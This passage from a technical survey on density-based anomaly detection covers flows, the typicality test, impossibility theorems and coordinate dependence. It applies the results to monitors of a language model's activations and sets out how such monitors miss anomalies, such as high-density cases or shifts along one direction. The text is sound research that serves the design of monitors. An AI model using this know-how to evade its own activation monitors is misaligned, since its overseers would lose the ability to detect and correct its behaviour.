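| Drawn from $p$ | 5,812 | 0 | −5,812 |
| Drawn from $q$ | 2,973 | 1,303 | −4,276 |

Samples from $q$ score 1,536 nats higher on average than samples from $p$, although the distributions barely overlap. Lengths are near 64 for samples from $p$ and near 32 for samples from $q$. The difference in score between one sample from each has a standard deviation of only 47 nats. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem apply Chebyshev's inequality to such differences, and here it guarantees that the sample from $q$ scores higher in at least 99.9% of pairs. The paradox disappears if the model is $q$ instead. Samples from $p$ then score 6,144 nats lower on average than normal data, because $p$ has higher entropy than $q$ and a large divergence from it.

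The published Glow figures fit this account. A Glow model trained on the SVHN house numbers encodes them at 2.057 bits per dimension, and one trained on CIFAR-10 encodes them at 2.389. If each model fitted its own data perfectly, SVHN's entropy would be 1.407 bits per dimension lower than CIFAR-10's, and its divergence from the CIFAR-10 model would be only 0.332. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the two datasets have similar average pixel values but SVHN has lower variance, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, much as $q$ sits inside $p$. Moving every pixel closer to mid-grey raised the density of both datasets.

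Entropy is defined for a distribution rather than a single image, so Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) used each image's size after lossless compression as a substitute in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. Across a dozen image collections, log density under models trained on CIFAR-10 was negatively correlated with compressed size, with coefficients below −0.9. In a controlled test, they averaged random-noise images over larger and larger blocks, and the density rose at every step until the image was a single flat colour. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports a similar dependence on complexity in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in stages.

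High dimension makes the problem worse. In the Gaussian example, the gap grows in proportion to the dimension $d$, while the random variation grows as $\sqrt{d}$. In four dimensions both are about 1.5 nats, so a fair number of pairs still rank correctly. In 4,096 dimensions the gap is 33 times the variation. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested this by keeping only some of the independent components of images. With a flow trained on CIFAR-100, a collection similar to CIFAR-10, the AUROC against house numbers rose from 0.08 to 0.35 when they reduced the number of components from 1,024 to 30.

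The entropy identity holds for any model, but it does not explain why the divergence is so small for house numbers under trained CIFAR-10 models. CIFAR-10's classes, such as trucks, do not overlap with house numbers, so a perfect model of CIFAR-10 should give house numbers zero density. The divergence would then be infinite and the average log density minus infinity. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge this and conclude that poor model fit may be part of the cause. Some researchers attribute the whole paradox to such estimation error.

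### High density with almost no probability

Flows trained on CIFAR-10 generate pictures that look like CIFAR-10 and never house numbers, even though the flows assign higher density to house numbers. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains that a region with high density can have almost no probability if its volume is small enough. The same is true of the region around the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian.

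Their example is a mixture of two widely separated Gaussians in three dimensions. One is a sheet, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny $\varepsilon$ in the third. The other is a thread, with $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in two, and a small share $\delta$ of the probability. The density at the centre of the thread is about $\delta\sigma/\varepsilon$ times that at the centre of the sheet. With $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, the density is about a thousand times higher at the centre of the thread, but only one sample in a million comes from the thread.

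Intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which points can vary appreciably. It is 2 for the sheet and 1 for the thread. Each missing direction multiplies the density by $\sigma/\varepsilon$. If unfamiliar images have 100 fewer directions of variation than normal ones and $\sigma/\varepsilon$ is only 10, the model can assign them $10^{-90}$ of its probability and still give them a density $10^{10}$ times higher than that of normal images. The pattern is one-way because giving high density to data with *more* directions of variation would take up so much probability that the model would start to generate such data.

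To test the idea, Kamkari and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension around an image by counting the directions in which a small change to $z$ noticeably changes the image. In a flow trained on clothing images, digits had higher density but lower intrinsic dimension than clothing. The flow also assigned lower density to clothing images it had generated itself than to digits, which suggests that a poor fit to the training images is not the only cause of the digits' higher density.

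High dimensionality explains how a model can assign high density to images of house numbers while giving them almost no total probability, but not why training produces that high density.

### What flows learn from pixels

Kirichenko and colleagues looked for that reason inside the flows. Many flows consist of coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the image, $x_{\text{id}}$, unchanged and uses it to transform the rest:

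$$x_{\text{change}} \leftarrow \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\exp\big(s(x_{\text{id}})\big)$$

A small network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$. A large $s$ raises the density through the volume term, but it also increases the magnitude of $z$, which lowers its Gaussian density unless $x_{\text{change}} + t$ is close to zero. Training therefore pushes each layer to predict the pixels it changes from the pixels it leaves unchanged. In the common checkerboard arrangement, every changed pixel sits between unchanged neighbours, so the local colour is a good prediction. This prediction works on almost any natural image, and it works best on images with large plain areas, such as pictures of house numbers.

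The flows still learned a shortcut when their layers alternated between the top and bottom halves of the image. The first layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it. This worked on digits even though the flow had been trained only on clothing. Narrowing the networks that compute $s$ and $t$ made such shortcuts harder to learn. The clothing flow then assigned lower density to digits than to clothing, but a flow trained on celebrity faces still assigned slightly higher density to house numbers than to faces.

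Flows have enough capacity to separate the collections. Kirichenko and colleagues explicitly trained one to lower the density of house numbers, and it did. But when they trained a flow to separate CIFAR-10 from celebrity faces, it still gave house numbers about the same density as CIFAR-10, so training on one known anomaly did little to help detect a new one. They also prove that the training objective does not determine the density of images outside the training set. Given any bounded density and a finite training set, one can construct another density that agrees with it on every training image and is arbitrarily high on any finite set of other images.

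In their experiment most relevant to activation monitoring, they fitted the flow to features instead of pixels. The features were the 1,792 numbers that EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on a large general collection, computed internally for each image. The AUROC for detecting images of house numbers rose from 0.06 to 0.73 when CIFAR-10 was the normal data, and from 0.06 to above 0.99 when celebrity faces were. The feature vectors still had more than half as many values as the original images, so lower dimension alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

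Coupling layers cannot fully explain the failure, since PixelCNN and Wang and colleagues' plain Gaussian fail in the same way without them. A broader version of the explanation still holds, in which most of an image's log density comes from how predictable its pixels are from their neighbours and very little comes from what the image depicts.

Few experiments separate these accounts. Kim and Yoon added random noise to images of house numbers, with a standard deviation of about 1% of the brightness range, and the AUROC against CIFAR-10 rose to nearly 1. They present this as evidence for the entropy account, because noise raises entropy. But noise also adds directions of variation and makes pixels harder to predict from their neighbours, so the result is expected under all three accounts. The accounts are also compatible, because a bias towards smooth images could produce the small divergence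 that the entropy account depends on.

### Corrections and the assumptions they add

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, subtract a second log density:

$$\text{score}(x) = \log p(x) - \log r(x)$$

A low score marks an anomaly. The background model $r$ has the same design as $p$ but trains on altered copies of the normal data. Random changes, typically to 10–20% of the positions, destroy the meaning of these copies. The method assumes that an image splits into independent background and meaningful parts, and that both models capture the background equally well. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC rose from 0.09 to 0.99 for telling digits from clothing and from 0.10 to 0.93 for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. The amount of random change was chosen using a separate collection of anomalies, which a monitor's designer may not have.

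Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that the ratio cancels the entropy, so data from $q$ score $D(q\,\|\,r) - D(q\,\|\,p)$ on average. The method can still fail if the background model is badly chosen. In the Gaussian example, let $r$ have twice the spread of $p$. Data from $p$ then score 1,303 on average and data from $q$ score 2,455, so the narrow distribution $q$ still looks more normal. The method also requires the unfamiliar data to be no further from the background model than the normal data are.

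Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor as the background model. If the compressor needs $L(x)$ bits for an image, they treat $2^{-L(x)}$ as its probability, and flag images for which $-\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$ is high. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers from 0.08 to 0.95. For CIFAR-100, which closely resembles CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose only from 0.58 to 0.74. The method assumes that a good general compressor exists for the type of data, and activations have no standard equivalent of PNG for images.

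Kamkari and colleagues flag an image if either its density or its estimated dimension is low. The method assumes that any anomaly with high density has fewer directions of variation than normal data. Their AUROCs are somewhat inflated because they use the best pair of thresholds at each false positive rate, which nobody could pick without seeing the anomalies.

Kim and Yoon's method, from February 2026, adds noise to each image before the flow scores it. A pretrained image classifier measures how similar the image is to stored normal images, and less similar images get stronger noise. The results are excellent, but the flow contributes little to them. Giving the flow only noise of the chosen strength, without the image, worked about as well. So did using the similarity itself as the score, which matched or beat the full method on nine of ten pairs of collections. Kim and Yoon argue that the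 flow helps when similarity is a weak signal. In a simulation with house numbers as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the abnormal data, the flow raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.82. However, plain log density from the same type of flow scores above 0.99 on that pair. The method depends on a feature extractor that can already tell normal from abnormal.

The table gives AUROCs for one pair of collections in both directions. Each research group used one type of flow for all its scores.

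| Score | CIFAR-10 normal, SVHN anomalous (Kamkari and colleagues) | SVHN normal, CIFAR-10 anomalous (same) | CIFAR-10 normal, SVHN anomalous (Kim and Yoon) | SVHN normal, CIFAR-10 anomalous (same) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log density | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Compressor correction | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Density and dimension | 0.94 | 0.99 | – | – |
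| Noise set by similarity | – | – | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Similarity alone | – | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The likelihood ratio did much worse in Kamkari and colleagues' tests than in the original paper, which suggests that its performance depends heavily on the models and settings. Corrections can also worsen a score that already worked well. When Kamkari and colleagues treated house numbers as normal and celebrity faces as anomalous, applying the ratio lowered their AUROC from 0.996 to 0.099. A monitor for unknown anomalies has to detect anomalies both simpler and more complex than normal traffic, because its designer can't know which kind will come next.

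### Which explanations apply to activations

The entropy identity holds for every density, so it applies to activations too. For example, if a model got stuck repeating one phrase, its activations might vary little and stay close to the trusted mean, where a high-density monitor raises no alarm.

The dimension explanation applies wherever data lie close to a low-dimensional surface. Network features seem to do so, though less extremely than pixels. Kim, Phee and Yoon estimate that CIFAR-10 images have an intrinsic dimension of 23 when represented by 512 network features and 11 when represented by their 3,072 raw pixel values. For SVHN, the estimates are 18 and 7. The intrinsic dimension of the features is still low enough that feature space can easily contain regions with high density but negligible probability.

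The checkerboard mechanism is specific to images. An activation's coordinates have no spatial order, so they have no neighbours from which to predict their values. But irrelevant variation can dominate the log density in other kinds of data too. Ren and colleagues trained a sequence model on bacterial DNA and found that its log density depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which is a poor indicator of whether a bacterium belongs to a known class. The log density detected new classes with an AUROC of 0.63, and the likelihood ratio raised this to 0.76.

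Something similar could happen in a residual stream. Suppose normal activations follow a standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, and a dangerous plan shifts them by five standard deviations along one direction. A probe on that direction would detect the shift almost perfectly. But the log density falls by only 12.5 nats on average, while its standard deviation across normal activations is about 45 nats, so using log density to detect the shift gives an AUROC of about 0.58.

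Tests on network features show weak detection more often than reversed detection. Kim and colleagues fitted flows to ten collections of image and text features, and log density beat six other deep-learning detectors on nine of them. On four of the text collections, though, its AUROCs were only 0.76, 0.65, 0.62 and 0.50. Kim and colleagues count a case as paradoxical only if most other detectors do clearly better. The collection of film reviews, where log density scored 0.50, does not qualify because the best of the other detectors reached only 0.54.

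## The typicality test and the case against it

If a model can assign unfamiliar data too much density as well as too little, an obvious remedy is to flag both. Nalisnick and colleagues turned this two-sided rule into a statistical test in 2019. The test detects most anomalous batches of images but does much worse on single images. Critics argued in 2021 that the rationale for the test is mistaken even where the test works.

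### The procedure

The test needs a fitted density $p$, the $N$ training examples, some held-out normal examples, and a batch of $M$ new inputs $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_M$ from a single source.

1. Estimate the entropy as the average surprise of the training examples, $\hat H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \log p(x_n)$.
2. Measure how far the new batch's average surprise lies from that estimate:

$$\hat\varepsilon = \left|-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log p(\tilde x_m) - \hat H\right|$$

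3. Draw 50 batches of $M$ examples from the held-out data, with replacement, and compute the same deviation for each. This kind of resampling is a bootstrap. The threshold is the 99th percentile of the 50 deviations.
4. Flag the new batch if its deviation exceeds the threshold.

The threshold comes from held-out data because a fitted model tends to assign slightly higher density to its training examples than to new normal ones. At run time, the monitor only computes the new batch's log densities and averages them.

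Nalisnick and colleagues also tried estimating the entropy from the model's own samples, which is closer to Shannon's definition but worked less well. With a Glow model of clothing images, the sample-based version flagged no batches of letters even at $M=25$, while the version based on training data flagged all of them. In practice, the test therefore compares the model's surprise on new inputs with its surprise on the training data, rather than with its entropy.

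### Results by batch size

The table shows the percentage of anomalous batches that the test flagged. False positive rates ranged from 0 to 5%, against a target of 1%.

| Model and normal data | Anomalous data | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, clothing | Digits | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, clothing | Letters | 8 | 69 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Digits | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Letters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
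| Variational autoencoder, clothing | Digits | 37 | 94 | 96 |
| Variational autoencoder, clothing | Letters | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet photographs | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |

The typicality test easily detects house numbers in batches of ten, even though a one-sided test on the CIFAR-10 model would rank them as more normal than CIFAR-10 itself. But the choice of model matters as much as the data. With the variational autoencoder, the test easily detects letters in batches of two. With PixelCNN, it cannot separate letters from clothing because their log densities have almost the same distribution. A slower test that also compares the images flagged every batch of ten letters with the same PixelCNN, picking up a difference that the log density did not reflect.

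The test performed poorly in two other cases. It flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches when CIFAR-10 was the normal data, even at $M=150$. With a Glow model of celebrity faces, the average surprise of CIFAR images was closer to the entropy estimate than that of new celebrity faces, so no threshold could flag the CIFAR images without also flagging the new faces.

Larger batches do not fix this kind of failure. If the model is accurate and the batch comes from a distribution $q$, the deviation converges to

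$$\big|\,h(q) + D(q\,\|\,p) - h(p)\,\big|$$

as $M$ grows. This is zero whenever $q$'s lower entropy exactly offsets its divergence from $p$. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out this weakness: the test accounts for the entropy of the normal data but not for that of the incoming data.

### One case at a time

Most of the test's power comes from averaging $M$ independent surprises, which divides their standard deviation by $\sqrt{M}$. Suppose surprise is roughly Gaussian and the mean surprise of anomalies differs from that of normal cases by one standard deviation. With a 1% false positive rate, the test then flags 6% of single cases, 12% of batches of two, 72% of batches of ten and 99% of batches of 25. The batch figures are close to the results for letters with Glow.

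A monitor that has to stop a conversation in progress often has only that conversation to test, because the ones before and after it may be harmless. Pooling it with harmless conversations makes the anomaly harder to detect. If one conversation in a batch of 25 is anomalous by one standard deviation, it moves the average by 1/25 of a standard deviation, while the noise in the average is 1/5 of a standard deviation. The tokens of one response form a batch from a single source, but they are not independent. If every pair of tokens had a correlation of 0.2 in surprise, the standard deviation of the average would never fall below about 45% of the single-token value, however long the response. Batches are better suited to a persistent source, such as a compromised account that sends hundreds of requests.

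In 2020, Wang and colleagues tested single images with a two-sided rule that measures distance from the median log density. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk repeated the comparison with a newer type of flow in *The Signal in the Noise* (2026). Both groups also proposed their own tests. The table gives AUROCs, with Wang and colleagues' PixelCNN++ results in the second to fourth columns and Bomatter and colleagues' results in the last three.

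| Normal, anomalous | Log density | Two-sided | White noise | Log density | Two-sided | Noise-space test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, faces | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Faces, CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Faces, house numbers | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

The two-sided rule corrects the reversed rankings for house numbers, but an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.79 is far too low for a monitor. In the newer experiment, the rule did worse than chance on faces. CIFAR-10 images vary widely in log density, and the faces cluster in the middle of that range, so a face looks more typical than most CIFAR-10 images. Bomatter and colleagues also found that the images with the highest typicality scores were ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. A service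 with mixed traffic could have the same problem.

### Tests that use more than the log density

Wang and colleagues start from the idea that a typicality test treats one input as a long sequence and checks whether the sequence behaves like independent draws. Turning images into truly independent sequences requires a near-perfect model, so they settle for a weaker property called white noise, in which the terms are uncorrelated and have equal variance. An autoregressive model predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones. Subtracting the prediction and rescaling leaves a sequence of residuals, which is white noise if the input is normal and the predictions are right. Their score is the Box–Pierce statistic

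$$Q = d\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat\rho_l^{\,2}$$

where $\hat\rho_l$ is the correlation between residuals $l$ places apart. For normal data, $Q/L$ is close to 1. A single true correlation of 0.1, with $d = 4{,}096$ and $L = 10$, pushes it above 4.

In their example, two numbers $a$ and $b$ with $a^2 + b^2 = 2$ repeat to form the vector $(a, b, a, b, \dots)$. Its average squared coordinate is exactly 1, so it passes a Gaussian typicality test. The white-noise test detects the repetition because, like strong typicality, it checks more than one average.

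The white-noise test was not always better than the two-sided test. With residuals from a small variational autoencoder, it scored 0.67 at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10, while the two-sided test scored 0.81. A version using only a plain Gaussian fit to the pixels scored 0.95 on the same pair, which suggests that these image collections differ mainly in texture. That version's score fell to 0.60 when Wang and colleagues compared different subjects from the same image source. The white-noise test also relies on pixel order, and they improved it by keeping only vertical correlations. An activation's coordinates have no such order, so a designer would have to look for correlations along the sequence of tokens instead.

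Bomatter and colleagues use a flow to map an image back to its noise vector, whose coordinates should look like thousands of independent draws from a standard Gaussian. They test the coordinates' distribution and correlation separately, then take the more extreme result. The method still works poorly on plain backgrounds, because the flow does not map them to independent Gaussian noise even when the image is normal.

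*Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) suggests that earlier detectors failed because they modelled pixels rather than meaning. It estimates typical sets from the features of self-supervised networks and reports better detection than other unsupervised methods. This approach is closer to monitoring a transformer than modelling pixels is, because a transformer's activations are also learned features.

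### No test beats guessing against every alternative

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, dispute the reasoning behind typicality tests. They begin with a theorem about all tests that judge one sample at a time. For any score, moving probability between inputs that receive the same score turns the distribution $P$ of normal inputs into a different distribution $Q$ with the same distribution of scores. Every threshold therefore flags samples from $Q$ as often as samples from $P$, and the AUROC is 0.5. The theorem requires only that different inputs can receive the same score, which is true of any score a monitor would use.

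The Gaussian shell makes this concrete. Let normal activations follow the standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, and let anomalous ones all point in a single direction $u$, with lengths distributed as in normal data:

$$X_{\text{bad}} = R\,u, \qquad R \sim \lVert X_{\text{normal}}\rVert$$

Log density depends only on length and therefore has the same distribution in both cases, so the one-sided test, the two-sided test and the batch test at any $M$ do no better than guessing. Yet these activations are as abnormal as the earlier vector with 64 in one coordinate and 0 in all the others.

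A test along $u$ would catch them, but no test can cover all directions. If $u$ is uniformly random, $Ru$ is an exact draw from the standard Gaussian, so any single-sample test's detection rate, averaged over all directions, equals its false positive rate. A test that does better than guessing for some directions must therefore do worse for others.

This theorem gives no reason to prefer another single-sample test over typicality, because it limits them all equally. Its alternatives also include every distribution other than $P$, even harmless ones. If someone removed all the flagged cases from normal traffic, the remaining traffic would follow a different distribution and never set off the alarm, but it would contain nothing to worry about. The theorem also covers only single samples. In the example, the dot product of two anomalous activations is about 4,096, while for two independent normal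 ones it is typically within 64 of zero, so a monitor that compares activations could find the pattern from two anomalous ones.

### Overlap, and wrong models that detect better

The support of a distribution is roughly the region where its density is above zero. If house numbers have high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, and not just under a fitted model, the supports of the two image distributions must overlap. Zhang and colleagues prove that no test can then be perfect, because some inputs could have come from either distribution. They find this implausible for house numbers and photographs of animals, which people can easily tell apart.

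However, overlap alone does not determine how many errors a test must make. Two Gaussians with the same mean, one with half the other's standard deviation, both have positive density everywhere. In 4,096 dimensions, a test on vector length can still separate them with a combined error rate below $10^{-198}$. Overlap matters in practice when both sources give substantial probability to the same cases, such as when an intruder and an administrator ask the same question.

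Zhang and colleagues also show that if the supports of normal and anomalous data overlap, a wrong model of normal data can detect anomalies better than the true distribution. They treated a published Glow model as the true distribution, generated 40,000 images from it and trained a second Glow model on them for only 50 epochs. The second model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it detected celebrity faces better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96 for the first.

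Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a simpler example. Normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and anomalies follow one with mean 2 and the same spread. Under the true density, points far from 0 on either side score low, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. If the model places the mean far below 0, larger values score lower, and the AUROC rises to 0.92, the best possible for these two distributions. Li and colleagues also fitted one Gaussian per class to an image classifier's features, and detection improved each time they deliberately made the covariances less accurate.

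All of this is consistent with the idea that the normal and anomalous distributions have overlapping supports. It follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which says that the most powerful test between two known distributions uses the ratio of their densities. A test that uses only the density of normal data leaves out the anomaly density, and an error in the estimated normal density can happen to compensate for that omission. But an error that helps detect anomalies on the right makes anomalies on the left harder to detect, and the designer can't tell which error to prefer without knowing something about the anomalies. A better fit to the trusted data therefore does not guarantee a better monitor.

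### Is the typical set an arbitrary choice?

Typicality tests are attractive because the typical set is small and holds nearly all the probability. Zhang and colleagues reply that this is true of many other sets. For example, if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the typical set for 100 tosses excludes the all-heads sequence but includes the sequence of 75 heads followed by 25 tails. Swapping these two sequences gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability, because all heads is $3^{25}$, or about 847 billion, times as probable as the sequence it replaces. Judged by size and probability alone, the new set is better. The typical set's distinguishing property is that its members have nearly equal probabilities, which anomaly detection does not require.

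The argument is correct, but a designer can still have a reason to exclude all heads. The coin produces that sequence with probability $3 \times 10^{-13}$ when working normally, and every time if it is stuck on heads. Excluding the sequence therefore adds almost no false alarms and catches a plausible fault. Most sequences with 75 heads have no comparable alternative explanation. The sequence in the example does, since someone could have switched the coin after 75 tosses, so a careful designer might exclude it as well.

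This defence rests on beliefs about what can go wrong, not on a property of the typical set. Sabeti and Høst-Madsen build such beliefs into their definition of atypicality. In their framework, which Wang and colleagues discuss, a sequence is atypical if some alternative model gives it a shorter description than the normal model does. The alternatives are hard to choose. If the class of models is very flexible, real regularities become hard to tell from chance ones.

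### The estimation-error account

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the fitted models are at fault. They assume that CIFAR-10 and house numbers have disjoint supports, so the true density of house numbers is zero and a model that gives them high density is wrong. This error can involve very little of the total probability. Suppose normal data are spread evenly over a million images, and a model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 others. Each wrong image then gets probability $10^{-6}$, slightly more than each normal image, but the model's average log probability on normal data falls by only about 0.01 from −13.82. With 100 wrong images, moving 0.01% is enough, and the fall is about 0.0001. Neither the usual training score nor the generated images would reveal the problem.

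They also showed that PixelCNN++ can learn to separate clothing from digits by density. Trained in the normal way on clothing, it gave an AUROC of 0.10 against digits. When they added a penalty for giving digits high density, the AUROC rose to 1.00, and the average log density of new clothing images dropped only from −1,550 to −1,562. On this account, the typicality test works because models have a known tendency to give simple images too much density, and the test flags excess density.

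The best evidence on the other side is an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which the true density was approximately known. They trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10, treated it as the true source of the data, and made outliers by setting half of its hidden variables to zero, the centre of their distribution. These outliers had higher density than normal samples under the source itself, so a perfect model would also have ranked them higher, as did a PixelCNN++ trained on the source's samples. High density for outliers is therefore not always an error, but the experiment does not show that house numbers are outliers of this kind.

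Nobody can settle the matter for real images, because the true density is unknown, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of disjoint supports is untestable. Their account has fewer difficulties with house numbers, since it does not require the CIFAR-10 distribution to include any. Kamkari and colleagues also assume that normal and unfamiliar images lie on separate surfaces. Researchers have kept using the test despite the dispute. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) notes the criticism and cites results on several benchmarks in favour of the typicality score.

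If estimation error is the whole problem, a sufficiently accurate density model would make the one-sided test reliable. But if some anomalies truly have high density, the monitor needs a second threshold or a different score, however accurate the density model is.

### What can be learned from normal data alone

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines when more data can fix estimation error. The learner is given samples only from the normal distribution and must output a region to accept. It is also given the set of possible pairs of normal and anomalous distributions, but not which pair it faces. The paper calls detection uniformly learnable if a fixed number of samples is enough for every possible pair, and non-uniformly learnable if the number may depend on the pair.

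The estimation-error account assumes that normal and anomalous data have disjoint supports, but this assumption is not enough for either kind. If a share $\alpha$ of test cases is anomalous, no learner can guarantee an expected error rate below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for all pairs of distributions with disjoint supports, because any finite sample is compatible with too many different supports. With 10% anomalies, this bound is 9%, while a monitor that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 10%.

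The results improve when the designer knows something more:

| Added assumption | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| A known minimum gap $\tau$ between the supports | Yes, non-uniformly |
| Disjoint supports, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes, non-uniformly |
| Disjoint supports, and the normal support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions |
| Disjoint supports, and normal data have a density on a convex support | Yes, non-uniformly |

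With a gap or a smooth normal density, detection becomes uniformly learnable if the normal support also has a known maximum diameter. With a gap, a simple learner accepts every point within $\tau$ of a training example. With a smooth density, another simple learner estimates the density and accepts regions where the estimate is high enough, which is a one-sided high-density rule. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real detectors may succeed because real data have such properties.

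These guarantees require enough samples, and in high dimensions that can be more than anyone can collect. Two draws from the standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions are about 90 apart. Even with a million training examples, the nearest one to a new normal activation is typically about 86 away. A learner that accepts points within $\tau$ of an example would need $\tau$ to be at least 86 to accept most normal cases. But the centre of the distribution is only about 64 from every example, so the learner would also accept the centre and many other points where normal data never fall. The approach is more practical if activations vary in far fewer than 4,096 directions.

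### Naming the cases of concern

Zhang and colleagues' main recommendation is to specify which anomalies matter. Bayes' rule shows what changes when a designer does:

$$\frac{P(\text{anomalous}\mid x)}{P(\text{normal}\mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{anomalous})}{P(\text{normal})}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

A test based only on $p(x)$ leaves out $q(x)$, the density of anomalies. If the designer knows $q$, the ratio $q/p$ is the best possible score, and the impossibility theorem no longer applies. A supervised probe can learn this ratio directly if labelled examples of the anomalies are available.

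Partial knowledge of how a dangerous plan shifts activations also helps. In the earlier example, the plan shifts them by five standard deviations along one direction. At a 1% false positive rate, a test on log density catches about 2% of such cases. If the designer knows only that the shift is along one of the 4,096 coordinate axes, she can catch about 61% by flagging any activation with an extreme coordinate. If she knows the exact direction, she can catch more than 99%.

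Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that this knowledge often transfers poorly. They trained a classifier on images of keyboards and porcupines, plus a third class of anomalies made up of cups and skyscrapers. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as anomalous, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble the normal classes more. In another test, they selected the feature directions that best separated one anomalous collection from normal images. This improved detection of that collection but worsened detection of others. A monitor for unseen kinds of misbehaviour therefore needs an assumption broad enough to cover new cases but specific enough to favour some directions over others.

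## How density depends on the choice of coordinates

Density is probability per unit of volume, so its value at a point depends on the coordinates used to measure volume. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that this undermines both high-density monitors and typicality tests. Their argument doesn't rely on estimation error or high dimension, so it applies even to a monitor that uses the exact reference distribution.

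### Stretching and squeezing

Suppose a smooth, reversible map $f$ turns each vector $x$ into $z = f(x)$. The change-of-variables formula, which normalizing flows also rely on, gives the new log density:

$$\log p_Z(z) = \log p_X(x) - \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The last term is the log of the factor by which $f$ expands volume around $x$. Density falls where the map spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

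Le Lan and Dinh illustrate this dependence by describing a Gaussian vector in terms of its length and direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the density of the length $r$ is proportional to $r^{4095}e^{-r^2/2}$, which is zero at the centre and highest near $r = 64$. A high-density monitor therefore flags the centre when it scores lengths but accepts it when it scores the original vectors.

*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) warns physicists about this effect in searches for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider. In its simplest example, a measurement $x$ has mean 0 in ordinary collisions and mean 1 in unusual ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The table gives the AUROCs, calculated from the exact densities, for a monitor that scores $x$ itself or one of two reversible functions of $x$.

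| Coordinate | Low density of ordinary collisions | Ratio of the two densities |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| $\Phi(x)$, the share of ordinary collisions below $x$ | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| $\tanh(x+2)$ | 0.25 | 0.76 |

The function $\Phi$ spreads ordinary collisions evenly between 0 and 1, which leaves no low-density region to flag. The tanh function squeezes large values together, so the density peaks near $x = 2$, where unusual collisions are relatively common. The ratio of the two densities is the same in all of these coordinates because the expansion factor appears in both and cancels.

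Routine nonlinear preprocessing, such as taking logarithms, can also have large effects. Kasieczka and colleagues fitted a flow to simulated collisions, describing each collision by either the masses of two particle jets or the logarithms of those masses, both of which physicists use. The most anomalous 1% of collisions under one description overlapped by only about 20% with the most anomalous 1% under the other, though errors in the fitted densities may account for some of the disagreement.

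### The invariance principle

Le Lan and Dinh compare anomaly detection to classification. A photograph of a cat shows a cat whether a computer stores it as a bitmap or in encrypted form, so a perfect classifier should give both versions the same label. They propose that an anomaly detector with unlimited data and model capacity should likewise give a case the same label after any continuous, reversible change of representation. This is the strongest form of the requirement that harmless re-encoding should not make a normal case abnormal.

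Neither the high-density set nor the typical set meets this standard. Take any density that is positive throughout a convex region, and replace each coordinate with its conditional rank:

$$z_i = P(X_i \leq x_i \mid X_1 = x_1, \dots, X_{i-1} = x_{i-1})$$

The new vectors fill the unit cube evenly. Their density is 1 everywhere, so a density threshold accepts either every point or none. The entropy and the surprise of every point are both 0, so every point is typical.

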